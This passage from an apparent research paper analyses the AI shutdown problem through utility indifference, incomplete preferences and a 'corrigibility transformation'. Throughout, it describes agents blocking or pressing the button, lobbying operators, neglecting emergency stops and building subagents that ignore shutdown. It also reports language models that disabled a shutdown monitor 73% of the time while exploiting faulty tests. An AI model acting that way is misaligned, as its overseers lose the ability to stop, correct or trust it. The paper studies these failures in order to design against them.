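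Holtman's agent still built the arm when it gambled, because the gamble produced the arm without using extra resources. The compensation does not discourage the agent from pressing the button when doing so uses no resources. Holtman's solution is to design the system so that pressing or disabling the button always takes resources, which an indifferent agent would rather use on its task. This seems workable for a button that designers can shield, but it is harder to guarantee when people decide whether to press the button and the agent can influence them just by talking.

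Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extends the method to any change of goal that people send through an input terminal, and finds a case in which some manipulation remains. In this version of the car factory, people who see the agent ignoring their update will eventually attack the factory and disable its petrol-car equipment. The actual agent never ignores an update, but its compensation depends on an imagined future in which it does, and carries on making petrol cars until the attack. Delaying the update lets the agent make more petrol cars before the imagined attack, so it lobbies for delay when it has intermediate lobbying power. The lobbying disappears at high levels of power, which Holtman finds encouraging. But the example shows a general difficulty with the method, because the value of carrying on depends on how people would treat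 an agent that refused to stop.

### Ignoring shutdown and neglecting the button

Until it sees whether the button has been pressed, Soares and colleagues' agent acts exactly as if it had the normal utility function and were sure that nobody would press the button. Armstrong stresses that the agent has no false beliefs. It may know that a press is likely, but the compensation stops this knowledge from affecting its choices. Thornley's Neutrality has a similar effect in a different way.

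This indifference can be wasteful. In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent stops production for a step to build equipment that would double its output of petrol cars, although it knows that people will press the button at the end of that step. It never uses the equipment. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and partly defends it. Civil servants keep awarding grants under the current policy until it changes, even if they know that the change is coming and that the grants are failing. A project team that plans as if its budget were safe spends nothing on lobbying to keep it. An agent that planned around its shutdown would have a reason to influence when it happened, so keeping control of the agent means accepting some waste.

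Neglect of the shutdown mechanism is more serious. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software for heavy construction machinery. Suppose that leaving out the emergency stop raises the value of the project from 10 to 10.01, but lowers the value of shutdown to −1,000 because the machines would keep running. The compensation is the project's expected value minus the expected value of shutdown, so it rises to 1,010.01 and cancels the loss for the agent. The agent therefore leaves out the stop, and would do so for even the smallest gain. Armstrong notes that an indifferent agent might even dismantle the button if it needed the raw materials, and says that designers must combine indifference with more active measures.

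Holtman's active measure is a penalty that subtracts 10,000 from the agent's utility whenever the world is in a state from which an agent with the shutdown goal could achieve less than a set minimum. The penalty applies both during normal operation and in the imagined future used for compensation, so it gives the agent no reason to hurry or delay a press. In a simulation where equipment needed after the press was going to fail, the agent with the penalty gave up one car to save it, while the agent without it let the equipment break. Soares and colleagues had argued that no agent can act exactly like a normal utility maximiser and also accept a loss to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Holtman's agent doesn't refute this, because the penalty changes the normal utility function. Designers still have to decide how much working shutdown equipment is worth and describe that equipment accurately.

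Holtman also makes the agent's reward function part of the world it reasons about, so the agent can foresee losing it and has a reason to protect it. Even so, one agent agreed to remove its compensation term in exchange for six extra petrol cars. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the number of cars needed rose to about 5,000. In another case, the agent could raise its compensation by building a device that would sabotage any agent with the pure shutdown goal. The device would never operate in reality, but it would lower $V_S$, which increases the compensation. Holtman discovered this problem when the safety proof turned out to need an extra assumption, and fixed it with a revised formula. Holtman argues that the design meets every requirement set by Soares and colleagues under stated conditions, including that the agent can always preserve its reward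 function. The remaining lobbying in the 2020 factory shows that an agent can meet all these requirements and still manipulate people.

### Sane pure bets

Some of these faults are unavoidable, because exact indifference conflicts with sensible betting. Suppose the chance of a press is 0.99 and the agent can take a bet that wins 1 if nobody presses the button and loses 1,000 if somebody does. The bet does not change the chance of a press. An agent with act-by-act compensation accepts the bet, because only the case without a press affects its choice.

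Two conditions make the conflict clear. Under *sane pure bets*, if two acts lead to the same chance of a press, the agent prefers the one with higher expected normal utility. Under *weak indifference*, the agent prefers one act to another if the first has higher expected normal utility both given a press and given no press, regardless of how the acts affect the chance of a press. An agent that violates weak indifference is willing to accept lower expected normal utility in both cases to change that chance.

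No agent can always satisfy both conditions without having circular preferences. Suppose an agent can either hold a meeting, after which its operators will press the button with probability 0.9, or send a report, after which they will press it with probability 0.1. The agent must also bet on whether they will press it. A correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one pays nothing, but there is a fee of 0.1 for betting on the more likely result.

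| Option | Value if pressed | Value if not pressed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting, bet on a press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Meeting, bet on no press | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Report, bet on no press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Report, bet on a press | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The agent prefers the first option to the second by sane pure bets, because both include the meeting and the first is worth more. It prefers the second to the third by weak indifference, because the third is 0.1 worse in both columns. It also prefers the third to the fourth by sane pure bets and the fourth to the first by weak indifference, so its preferences are cyclic.

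Every design must therefore give up one of the conditions. The compensation of Soares and colleagues satisfies weak indifference but fails on bets. Holtman's comes closer to sane betting, because its imagined future starts from a world in which somebody has pressed the button and the agent has lost any bet against the press. But such a bet gives the agent a reason to influence the button, and Holtman reports that the compensation doesn't cancel such incentives. In one simulation, a 1% rise in a single step's production was enough to make the agent press or disable the button.

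The shutdown problem may still be solvable despite this conflict, because it is not obvious that designers should want sane pure bets in every case. Suppose two medical research plans both make it very unlikely that the shutdown button is pressed. The first satisfies the operators through careful work, and the second secretly changes their minds. If the second plan produces more, the condition requires the agent to prefer it. A good design might violate the condition in a few predictable situations where the losses have a known limit. An agent that will accept a bet at any odds doesn't meet that standard.

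### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a method that does not condition on whether the shutdown button is pressed. Designers first give the agent a way to refuse any shutdown order or change of goal without penalty. They then score each act by the long-run value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused, and add a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives this score as soon as it chooses the act, and cares about nothing that happens later.

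In the button example, leaving the button alone and refusing to shut down scores 10, while blocking it and refusing scores 9. A bonus of 0.1 for accepting shutdown raises these scores to 10.1 and 9.1 if the agent accepts. The agent gains nothing by blocking the button because it could have refused without penalty, and the bonus leads it to accept. It also has no reason to manage the news. If it built the coin-operated arm and refused to shut down, it would still get nothing on tails, so building the arm scores 5, the same as watching the coin.

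Hudson proves that, until someone requests a change, the transformed agent achieves the original goal as well as an untransformed agent would. The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no value to its own preservation and that other people respond only to the agent's actions, not to its goal. As in Holtman's design, the agent has no firm reason not to prevent an order if doing so doesn't reduce its utility, so interfering with the channel must reduce its utility somewhat. An extension covers agents that the agent creates, but only if the designers can identify which actions would create agents unwilling to accept changes.

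Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting faults in the tests. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to do this. When told simply to pass the tests, and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. They still exploited the tests in about 92% of cases, so the transformation changed how they responded to shutdown without weakening their pursuit of the task. But the models got this goal from a prompt, and results from models trained to have it would be stronger evidence.

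The transformation can give different scores to two acts that both lead to certain shutdown with exactly the same results, because refusing shutdown would have led to different results in each case. It therefore doesn't produce an ordinary utility function over outcomes. Designers who applied it to a set of utility functions would have to compare acts by the scores each function in the set gives them, since the lotteries those acts produce would not determine the ranking.

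## Checking what the whole set inherits when every member is indifferent

When designers have compensated every utility function in an agent's set for shutdown, it follows from the definitions that the agent as a whole is indifferent too, but only if the compensation reflects what the agent will actually do. Even then, an agent that is indifferent before somebody presses the button may not obey afterwards.

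### Why a tie carries over

Let $p$ be the lottery that follows if somebody presses the button and $q$ the lottery that follows if nobody does. Suppose every member gives them the same expected utility. Then every member ranks each lottery at least as high as the other, so $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim p$, which means the agent is indifferent between them.

The members don't have to agree about anything else. Write $(10, 6)$ for an option with expected utility 10 under $u_1$ and 6 under $u_2$. If carrying on is worth $(10, 6)$ and the designers add compensation that makes shutdown worth $(10, 6)$ too, the agent is indifferent between them, no matter how differently the two functions rank its other options.

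The agent is also indifferent to how likely a press is. If the chance of a press is $x$, the expected utility under each member is

$$x\,\mathbf{E}_p[u] + (1-x)\,\mathbf{E}_q[u],$$

which is the same for every $x$ when the two expectations are equal. Thorstad lists a similar property among the assumptions of Thornley's theorem: moving probability between two lotteries leaves the agent indifferent if it was indifferent between them. For an agent described by a set of utility functions, this follows from the arithmetic.

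A reviewer has to check the equality for each member separately. Shutdown at $(6, 10)$ and carrying on at $(10, 6)$ have the same utility range and average, but the agent has a preferential gap between them. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2010), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, give a stronger example with two sets of three functions. In both sets, the utilities of options $x$ and $y$ range from 0 to 1. Yet every function in one set gives $x$ at least as much utility as $y$, and every function in the other gives $y$ at least as much as $x$.

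### A tie and a gap cannot hold for the same pair

An agent that is indifferent between two options ranks each at least as high as the other, while an agent with a gap between them ranks neither at least as high as the other. Utility indifference requires a tie and the incomplete-preferences proposal requires a gap, so no pair of options can satisfy both. If the designers give shutdown and carrying on the same utilities, $(10, 6)$, under the two members of the set, adding 0.1 to one option's utility under both members makes the agent prefer that option.

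The conflict is worse for an agent that should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (POST). If the earlier money-earning agent is indifferent between the short trajectory and the one-dollar trajectory, it must prefer the two-dollar trajectory to the short one. A single case of indifference between trajectories of different lengths therefore creates a preference that POST forbids.

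An agent can still be indifferent between some pairs of options and have gaps between others. Utility indifference makes an agent indifferent between two lotteries, each of which may contain many trajectories. Suppose an agent that writes reports will, if it carries on, produce either a thorough report worth $(10, 4)$ or a short one worth $(4, 10)$, with equal chances. Carrying on is worth $(7, 7)$, so the designers compensate shutdown to $(7, 7)$. The agent is now indifferent between shutdown and carrying on, but has a gap between shutdown and either report. But it doesn't satisfy POST, because it would prefer shutdown to a basic report worth $(6, 6)$.

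### Whether the choice of set matters

Once the designers have adjusted every member to be indifferent between $p$ and $q$, the agent's indifference doesn't depend on which set they wrote down. Different sets can represent the same preferences, but any set that represents these preferences must also make the agent indifferent between $p$ and $q$, which requires every member to rank them equally.

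A geometric argument gives the same result and also shows what designers can do to the members without breaking the tie. Collect all the functions that tie the two lotteries:

$$T = \{f : \mathbf{E}_p[f] = \mathbf{E}_q[f]\}.$$

If $f$ and $g$ belong to $T$, so do their sum and every multiple of either, including negative multiples, which makes $T$ a linear subspace. It contains every constant function, because a constant has the same expected value under any lottery. It is also closed, so it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its functions. Convergence here means that the functions' values converge at each lottery separately, and such limits preserve ties. McCarthy and colleagues prove their uniqueness result for this kind of convergence. By that result, every set with the same preferences lies inside the closed cone generated by the members and the constants. Since $T$ contains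 the members and the constants, it contains the whole cone.

A reviewer therefore needs to test only the members that generate the rest. The argument also holds for many ties at once, such as one for each possible history in Armstrong's original method, because the functions that satisfy all of them also form a closed subspace. Armstrong calls the adjustment a filter and notes that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so if an agent has modified itself, a reviewer could apply the filter to each member again and see whether anything changes.

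Designers might also change the set before they adjust it, for example by adding the average of two members. The result is the same as if they had adjusted the set first, as long as they hold the agent's future behaviour and beliefs fixed. The compensation is then a difference between two expected values, so the compensation for an average is the average of the compensations. If each member has a separate function for scoring shutdown, designers who rescale a member must rescale its function too.

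### Pareto indifference and Harsanyi's theorem

Economists have studied a similar question about people. In a theorem published in 1955, John Harsanyi asked how a society's preferences should depend on those of its members. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state the central condition, Pareto indifference: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. When the people and the society all maximise expected utility, this holds exactly when society's utility function has the form

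$$u_0 = \theta_1u_1 + \theta_2u_2 + \dots + \theta_nu_n + \gamma,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are weights and $\gamma$ is a constant. Some weights may be negative. Under the stronger condition that society ranks $p$ at least as high as $q$ whenever everyone does, designers of such a society can take them all to be zero or positive.

An agent described by a set of utility functions automatically satisfies Pareto indifference, with the functions in place of people. Harsanyi's theorem becomes useful if designers want to replace the set with a single function, perhaps because the gaps in the agent's preferences leave too many choices open. The new function keeps every tie the members share exactly when it is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Even $3u_1 - u_2$ would keep the tie over shutdown. It is still a poor choice, because it ranks $(9, 1)$ above $(10, 6)$ even though $(10, 6)$ is better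 under both members. But if the designers add another term, such as a bonus for each hour of operation, the tie can break.

Danan and colleagues extend the theorem to people and societies with incomplete preferences, each described by a set of utility functions. Under Pareto indifference, every function in society's set is still a sum of people's functions, but the sum may add one of a person's functions and subtract another of the same person's. The result applies to an agent that works for several people who each have incomplete preferences. If designers adjust every function in every person's set, an agent that satisfies Pareto indifference will be indifferent to shutdown, but if they miss one function, the condition no longer guarantees anything about shutdown.

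There is no neutral way to turn such sets into a single complete ranking. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) considers rules that do this for any collection of sets. It proves that a rule must be indifferent between all options if it satisfies Pareto indifference and Independence, and if its ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. The proof enlarges each person's set until every function that favours $x$ has a counterpart that favours $y$ by the same amount. The rule's ranking must then be indifferent between $x$ and $y$, and Independence implies that it stays indifferent after the extra functions are removed. Designers who want a single function therefore have to choose the weights for a particular agent and defend that choice.

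### Choosing between acts

The tie concerns what happens after a given act, but the agent also has to choose between acts that make a press more or less likely. With compensation recalculated for each act, a member's score for an act is its expected utility if nobody presses the button. The earlier example of blocking the button works in the same way with two members. Shutdown is worth 0 under both before compensation:

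| Act | Chance of a press | Value if not pressed | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | (10, 6) | (5, 3) | (10, 6) |
| Block the button | 0.1 | (9, 5) | (8.1, 4.5) | (9, 5) |

Both members rank blocking the button above leaving it alone when there is no compensation. Compensation reverses both rankings, so the agent then prefers to leave the button alone, whatever decision rule it uses for gaps. These scores violate Independence, so the expected multi-utility theorem does not cover them, but the unanimity rule still applies because it needs only one score for each act from each member.

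The result depends on blocking being worse than not blocking under every member. If blocking were worth $(9, 7)$, the agent would have a gap between the two acts and might block the button. The gain under $u_2$ would come from the task, not from avoiding shutdown, but the operators would still lose access to the button. An agent with a single compensated function blocks the button only if this doesn't make its task go worse, while an agent with a set may block it even if that lowers utility under some members.

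The agent also inherits the faults of compensation. One example is the agent that builds an arm to press its button if a coin lands tails. If both members assign 10 to heads and 0 to tails, building the arm scores $(10, 10)$ and watching the coin scores $(5, 5)$, so the agent prefers to build it. If $u_2$ instead assigns 10 to tails and 0 to heads, building the arm scores $(10, 0)$. The agent then has a gap between the two options and no longer prefers to build the arm, though it still might. Disagreement between members gives less protection against the agent neglecting its shutdown equipment. Under weak unanimity, if leaving out an emergency stop adds 0.01 under $u_1$ and changes nothing under $u_2$, the agent prefers to leave it out.

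The designers can only estimate the compensation, so they will make small errors. With a single function, any error gives the agent a preference about shutdown. With $n$ members whose errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the errors all go the same way with probability $2^{1-n}$. That is one half for two members and about 0.002 for ten. Otherwise the members disagree and the agent has a gap. But a mistake about something that affects every member, such as what the agent will do next, can make all the errors go the same way.

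### Compensating for the wrong plan

Suppose the agent can follow plan A, worth $(10, 0)$, or plan B, worth $(0, 10)$. It has a gap between them, so it tosses a coin, and carrying on is worth $(5, 5)$. A designer who looks at each function separately might set its compensation at 10, the value of its best plan. Shutdown is then worth $(10, 10)$, and the agent prefers it to carrying on. Raising the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.9 is worth $0.8 \times (10 - 5) = 4$ under each member, so the agent would give up anything less than 4 under each to bring this about. No rule for handling gaps would prevent this, because shutdown is worth more than carrying on under both members.

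This mistake is easy to make because it is harmless with a single function. Armstrong and O'Rourke define one form of compensation by the policy the agent was following and another by the best available policy. The two are equal for an agent that always follows the best policy for its only reward function. They differ here because no single plan is best under both members. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a related mistake with a single function. If a system's reward for shutting down equals what it would expect on reaching the button, it may still have a reason to avoid the button.

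Using each member's best plan also makes the choice of set matter again. Suppose a third plan, a compromise, is worth $(6, 6)$, and a designer adds the average $w = (u_1 + u_2)/2$ to the set before adjusting it. The compromise is the best plan under $w$, so $w$ gets compensation of 6, while the average of the other two compensations is 10. Adding $w$ should not change the agent's preferences, but it does. With only $u_1$ and $u_2$, a gamble with a 90% chance of shutdown and a 10% chance of plan A is worth $(10, 9)$, so the agent prefers it to the compromise. Under $w$, the gamble is worth only 5.9 and the compromise 6, so adding $w$ creates a gap.

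In the original example, with only plans A and B, the designers can restore the tie by setting compensation at 5 for each member, provided that the agent actually tosses a coin. If it follows plan A instead, carrying on is worth $(10, 0)$ and shutdown $(5, 5)$. Raising the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.9 then loses 4 under $u_1$ and gains 4 under $u_2$, so the agent has a gap about the button where the designers intended a tie. Suppose it could lower the chance from 0.9 to 0.1 by giving up 0.5 under each member. If it had a tie about the button, that loss would be enough to make it refuse. But with the gap, blocking gains 3.5 under $u_1$ and loses 4.5 under $u_2$, so the agent has no preference and might block the button.

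The designers therefore have to know the agent's plan before they can calculate the compensation. Soares and colleagues considered whether this is circular, since the compensation depends on the agent's later acts and those acts depend on its adjusted utility. With one utility function it isn't, because the compensation is the same for every act after a press and so cannot affect which act is best. The same is true of each function in a set. But unanimity often leaves several plans open, so the expected values are undefined until the designers specify how the agent chooses among them.

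The algorithm for utility indifference in *Human Control* suggests a workable order. It finds the agent's later policy, then calculates the compensation, and only then chooses the agent's first act. For a set of utility functions, the designers would first have to choose a decision rule and use it to find the plan the agent would follow if nobody pressed the button. If the rule involves a coin toss, they would also have to recalculate the compensation after the toss. Once the agent has settled on plan A, the correct compensation is $(10, 0)$.

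### Members with different beliefs

So far the members have shared one set of probabilities. Suppose instead that each comes with its own belief about whether a project will succeed, and that failure and uncompensated shutdown are worth nothing. Success is worth 10 under $u_1$, with probability 0.8, and 20 under $u_2$, with probability 0.2. The designers compensate each member according to its own probability, and later merge the two by adding the utilities and averaging the probabilities:

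| | Value of success | Chance of success | Carrying on | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 8 |
| $u_2$ | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Merged agent | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 12 |

Each member is indifferent between shutting down and carrying on, but the merged agent prefers to carry on. Reducing the chance of a button press from 0.5 to 0.1 is worth 1.2 to it. If the member with the higher probability of success also had the higher value, shutdown would be worth $16 + 2 = 18$ and the merged agent would prefer to be shut down.

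The two members reach the same verdict for different reasons, which Philippe Mongin called "spurious unanimity". Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a small, poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and people that it ends a way of life they consider backward. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge only to make it slightly more convenient. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside organisation no reason to build the bridge, because their reasons conflict. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war, each confident of its own prospects.

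In Mongin's formal version, one person prefers outcome $c$ to $c'$ and thinks an event $E$ likely, while the other prefers $c'$ and thinks $E$ unlikely. Suppose one act produces $c$ if $E$ happens and $c'$ if it doesn't, and a second act does the reverse. Both people prefer the first act. If each assigns 1 to the preferred outcome and 0 to the other, and their probabilities for $E$ are 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, each values the first act at 0.8 and the second at 0.2. Adding their utilities and averaging their probabilities makes the two acts equal. Merging therefore removes a preference that both people share, unlike in the shutdown example, where it removes a shared tie.

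A different way of merging would not solve the problem in general. Mongin cites a theorem about an observer who follows the same axioms as the people and respects their unanimous strict preferences. Under some technical conditions, that observer must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. No consistent ranking exists if the observer must be indifferent whenever everyone is, and must prefer one option to another whenever someone ranks it higher and no one ranks it lower. Danan and colleagues also note that Harsanyi's positive result does not extend to people with different beliefs.

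The tie in the table survives if the designers never merge the members. An agent that follows the unanimity rule over pairs of beliefs and utilities compares 8 with 8 and 4 with 4, so it is indifferent. But designers would be unwise to rely on this if any later step, such as a way of choosing between options with a gap, adds up utilities across members.

The safer course is to settle on one probability distribution before calculating the compensation. If the chance of success is 0.5 for both members, the compensations are 5 and 10, and the merged agent values both shutdown and carrying on at 15. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that designers should use the agent's own model of the world even where it differs from the true one. A set with several beliefs has no single model, so the designers have to choose one. The members can still disagree about how likely a press is, as long as they agree about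 what would follow with and without one, because the compensated value doesn't depend on the chance of a press.

Averaging may also be a poor way to choose the shared probability. Mongin describes an urn containing mostly black balls, from which two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back without showing the other. Suppose one ball in ten is white and both people draw white. Each gives a probability of 0.1 that the total number of white balls drawn is even, since that requires the other person to have drawn white too. The average is also 0.1, but an observer who understands the set-up can infer from their answers that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. If an agent's beliefs come from separate sources of evidence, its designers should combine the evidence where they can.

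### Obeying once somebody has pressed the button

An agent that is indifferent to whether the button is pressed won't necessarily shut down when somebody presses it. After the press, the compensation no longer affects the agent's choices, so the agent acts on the utility functions that score shutdown. If it has a set of these functions, it prefers to shut down only if they all agree that shutting down is better.

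They might disagree for good reasons. Soares and colleagues point out that it is hard to define what an agent in the middle of a construction project should do when told to stop, since dropping control of heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby. Suppose the agent is operating a crane with a load in the air, and two functions $s_1$ and $s_2$ score its options after a press:

| Act after a press | Score under $s_1$ | Score under $s_2$ |
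|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 10 | 4 |
| Carry on working | 0 | 5 |
| Lower the load, then stop | 6 | 10 |

If the agent can only stop at once or carry on, it has a gap between obeying and disobeying, because neither is better under both functions. The compensation doesn't reveal this problem, since it subtracts whatever score the agent expects after a press. If the agent is going to carry on, the compensation subtracts $(0, 5)$ and the tie before the press still holds. The agent then has no reason to prevent a press, but it might ignore one. Adding the option of lowering the load before stopping solves the problem in this case, because that option is better than carrying on under both functions.

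The designers can give every member the same function for scoring shutdown. *Human Control* uses one that assigns 0 to shutting down and $-k$ to anything else. All members then favour shutting down if the agent knows that somebody has pressed the button. If it is unsure, it also has to consider what it would lose by stopping unnecessarily. At even odds, shutting down is better under a member only if $k$ exceeds that member's gain from carrying on when nobody has pressed the button. The designers therefore have to base $k$ on the member with the largest gain, or choose a separate $k$ for each member to match its scale.

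This solution assumes that the agent can still obey. The result for utility indifference in *Human Control* requires that, whatever the agent did first, some later course of action shuts down the whole system, including any subagents. Using a set of utility functions doesn't make this condition easier to meet. If building a subagent that ignores the button makes the task go slightly better under every member of the set, the agent prefers to build it, and may then be unable to shut down the whole system after the button is pressed.

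## Choosing a decision rule and keeping to it over time

Designers can't set the compensation for shutdown until they know what the agent would do if nobody pressed the button. Unanimity among the utility functions in the set often doesn't determine this, so designers need a decision rule for cases where the functions disagree. The rule also has to work over a series of choices, because an agent that makes each choice separately can end up with an outcome that every function ranks below another the agent could have reached.

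### What the rules have in common

When compensation is recalculated for each act, an act's score under each utility function in the set is the act's expected utility if nobody presses the button. The scores don't depend on the probability of a press, so two acts can have identical scores under every function even if one leads to a press with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9. A rule that uses only the scores can't favour either of these acts, whether it adds the scores, takes the lowest or compares them one utility function at a time.

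The scores have to be expected values. This excludes one natural cautious rule, which takes the lowest utility that any member assigns to each outcome and then averages these minimums. Suppose the earlier agent tosses a coin between plans worth $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$, with shutdown correctly compensated to $(5, 5)$. Whichever way the coin lands, one of the members assigns 0 to the result, so carrying on scores 0 under this rule while shutdown scores 5. The agent would try to get itself shut down even though every member is indifferent. If the rule averages first and then takes the minimum, both options score 5.

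### Five rules compared

Acts that affect the button usually affect the task too, and then the rules differ. Suppose leaving the button alone is worth $(10, 6)$ and blocking it is worth $(11, 5)$. Blocking saves the time the agent would spend answering its operators' questions, but $u_2$ values the answers more than the time. The last column of the table multiplies $u_2$ by ten, which doesn't change the agent's preferences.

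| Rule | Leave (10, 6) or block (11, 5) | Leave (10, 60) or block (11, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either | Either |
| Status quo, with leaving as the default | Leave | Leave |
| Equal weights | Indifferent | Leave |
| Largest minimum expected value | Leave | Block |
| Random member, equal chances | Block half the time | Block half the time |

Under maximality, the agent may choose any option unless it prefers another available one. Neither blocking the button nor leaving it alone is better under both utility functions, so the agent may block it. Under the stricter status quo rule, which goes back to Truman Bewley's work on uncertain beliefs, the agent leaves its default option only for one that every utility function in the set ranks higher. Since $u_2$ ranks blocking lower, the agent does not switch from its default to blocking.

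Fixed weights turn the set into a single utility function. The tie over shutdown remains, as it does in any weighted sum of the members, but the choice between other acts depends on scales that the agent's preferences don't determine. The philosopher Simon Goldstein describes a related problem for an agent that averages its present and future utility functions. The agent has made 500 paperclips, worth 1 each. It can make 500 more, or switch to a new goal and make 500 staples, worth 10 each. Keeping its goal scores 1,000. Changing it scores 500 under the old function and 5,000 under the new one, an average of 2,750, so the agent accepts the change. It would also gain by manipulating people into giving it a goal with even larger numbers. Goldstein suggests giving such functions less weight. Designers who use fixed weights for a set therefore have to make sure that the agent can't gain by having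 members added or rescaled.

Choosing the option with the largest minimum expected value protects whichever member scores lowest, but the scales also affect which member that is. In the original example, the minimums are 6 for leaving and 5 for blocking. After the rescaling, they are 10 and 11, so the agent blocks the button.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied agents that draw a utility function at random from a set and maximise it. Rescaling the functions doesn't change how such an agent chooses, but changing the set can. Suppose three plans are worth $(10, 0)$, $(0, 10)$ and $(6, 6)$ according to $u_1$ and $u_2$. An agent that draws either $u_1$ or $u_2$ never picks the third plan, which is the compromise. Adding the average of $u_1$ and $u_2$ to the set leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but an agent that draws each of the three functions equally often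 would pick the compromise a third of the time.

None of these rules would reliably keep the agent from blocking the button if blocking were worth $(11, 7)$. Every utility function in the set would then rank blocking higher, and four of the five rules would require it, including the minimum rule, since 7 is more than 6. Designers can prevent this only by changing the values, for example by penalizing interference.

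### Ties and defaults

The agent can influence the button in some ways without giving anything up. Exact compensation then produces a tie, and a rule based on the members' scores gives the agent no reason either to interfere or to refrain. Holtman's simulated agent built its button-pressing arm in this situation. Other researchers aim to train agents to break ties at random, for a different purpose, but such an agent would sometimes interfere with the button. The designers therefore have to make leaving the button alone the default.

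What counts as leaving the button alone depends on the agent's default behaviour. Suppose the operators ask how a project is going. They would press the button with probability 0.6 after an honest answer, 0.3 after silence and 0.1 after a flattering answer, and the project would go equally well in each case. If the default is to do nothing, the agent stays silent and keeps its operators from learning what they need to know. A better default is the behaviour the designers would want regardless of what the operators then decided, which here is an honest answer.

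A default that covers everything the agent does makes the agent too cautious. An agent whose default is a standard report worth $(7, 7)$ would never write a thorough one worth $(10, 4)$, even if its users would be happy with either. Danan's work on social choice suggests a way to avoid this, in which a decision-maker can rely on unanimity where it gives an answer and otherwise fall back on a complete ranking. In Danan's account, unanimity keeps the guidance coherent and the fallback ensures that there is always some guidance.

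The fallback should not govern actions that affect the button. One of Danan's conditions favours an option that has the same value under every function over any option that is worse under at least one of them, which leads to the minimum rule. If the agent has settled on a plan worth $(10, 0)$ but its compensation is still $(5, 5)$ from before the coin toss, the fallback would favour shutdown. It would be safer to let the agent use a fallback to choose among plans that leave the button alone, and let it depart from its chosen plan in ways that affect the button only if the departure is better under every function. This keeps the protection of the status quo rule without requiring unanimity for ordinary work.

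### When the set tolerates errors

The status quo rule also protects against small mistakes in the compensation. Suppose shutdown is worth 0.5 too much under $u_1$ and 0.5 too little under $u_2$. Raising the chance of a button press by 0.8 then gains 0.4 under $u_1$ and loses 0.4 under $u_2$. Under the status quo rule, the agent leaves the button alone. Under maximality, it may raise the chance, and may even give up 0.1 under each member to do so, because the net result, $(0.3, -0.5)$, is still a gain under $u_1$.

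Under the status quo rule, the agent acts on faulty compensation only when all the errors have the same sign. For $n$ independent errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of this is $2^{1-n}$, as given earlier, or 6.25% for five members. The other rules don't require the errors to agree. With fixed weights, the agent acts on the weighted average of the errors, which is smaller than a typical error but almost never exactly zero. An agent that draws a member at random acts on that member's error, and one that uses the minimum rule acts on the error of the lowest-scoring member. If interference has no downside for the agent, even a tiny error is enough to make it interfere.

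A chance of 6.25% is still high for an agent that runs for a long time. If it meets a hundred situations with fresh, independent errors, all five errors will agree at least once with probability 99.8%. With ten members, the probability is 18%. A penalty for interfering helps more than adding members. If no error exceeds 0.5 and the agent can change the chance of a press by at most 0.8, it gains at most 0.4 from interfering under any member. A penalty of 0.5 under each member outweighs that gain, so leaving the button alone is better under all of them.

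Correlated errors remove most of the benefit of having several members. Suppose a shared mistake pushes all the errors in one direction half the time, and the errors are otherwise independent. With five members, all the errors go in the same direction 53% of the time, and adding members can't bring this below 50%. A shared mistake is likely when every expected value comes from the same model of the world. If the model overestimates how long a project will last, it will probably overestimate the value of continuing under every member that assigns value to the project. Adding members that are averages of other members doesn't help, because their errors are averages of those members' errors.

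This conflicts with the earlier advice to settle on a single probability distribution before calculating the compensation. That advice protects designers who might later merge the members, but it makes the errors more alike. Designers who are sure they will never merge the members could instead estimate each member's compensation separately and rely on the status quo rule when the estimates disagree.

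### Keeping to one plan

Most work takes several steps, so the agent also needs a way to carry its choice from one step to the next. Imagine an agent that buys a tool and then chooses a task:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for task 1 | (10, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Tool for task 2 | (3, 0) | (0, 10) |
| General tool | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

If the agent draws a member once, with equal chances, and follows it throughout, it matches the tool to the task. It gets $(10, 0)$ half the time and $(0, 10)$ half the time, for an average of $(5, 5)$. If it draws again before choosing the task, it ends up in each of the four cells in the top two rows equally often. The average is

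$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big[(10,0) + (0,3) + (3,0) + (0,10)\big] = (3.25, 3.25).$$

Both members would have preferred the general tool.

Foresight doesn't solve this. An agent that has drawn $u_1$ and expects to draw again values the tool for task 1 at 5, because half the time it will draw $u_1$ again and get 10. It values the general tool at only 4, so it still buys the specialised one. By symmetry, an agent that has drawn $u_2$ buys the tool for task 2.

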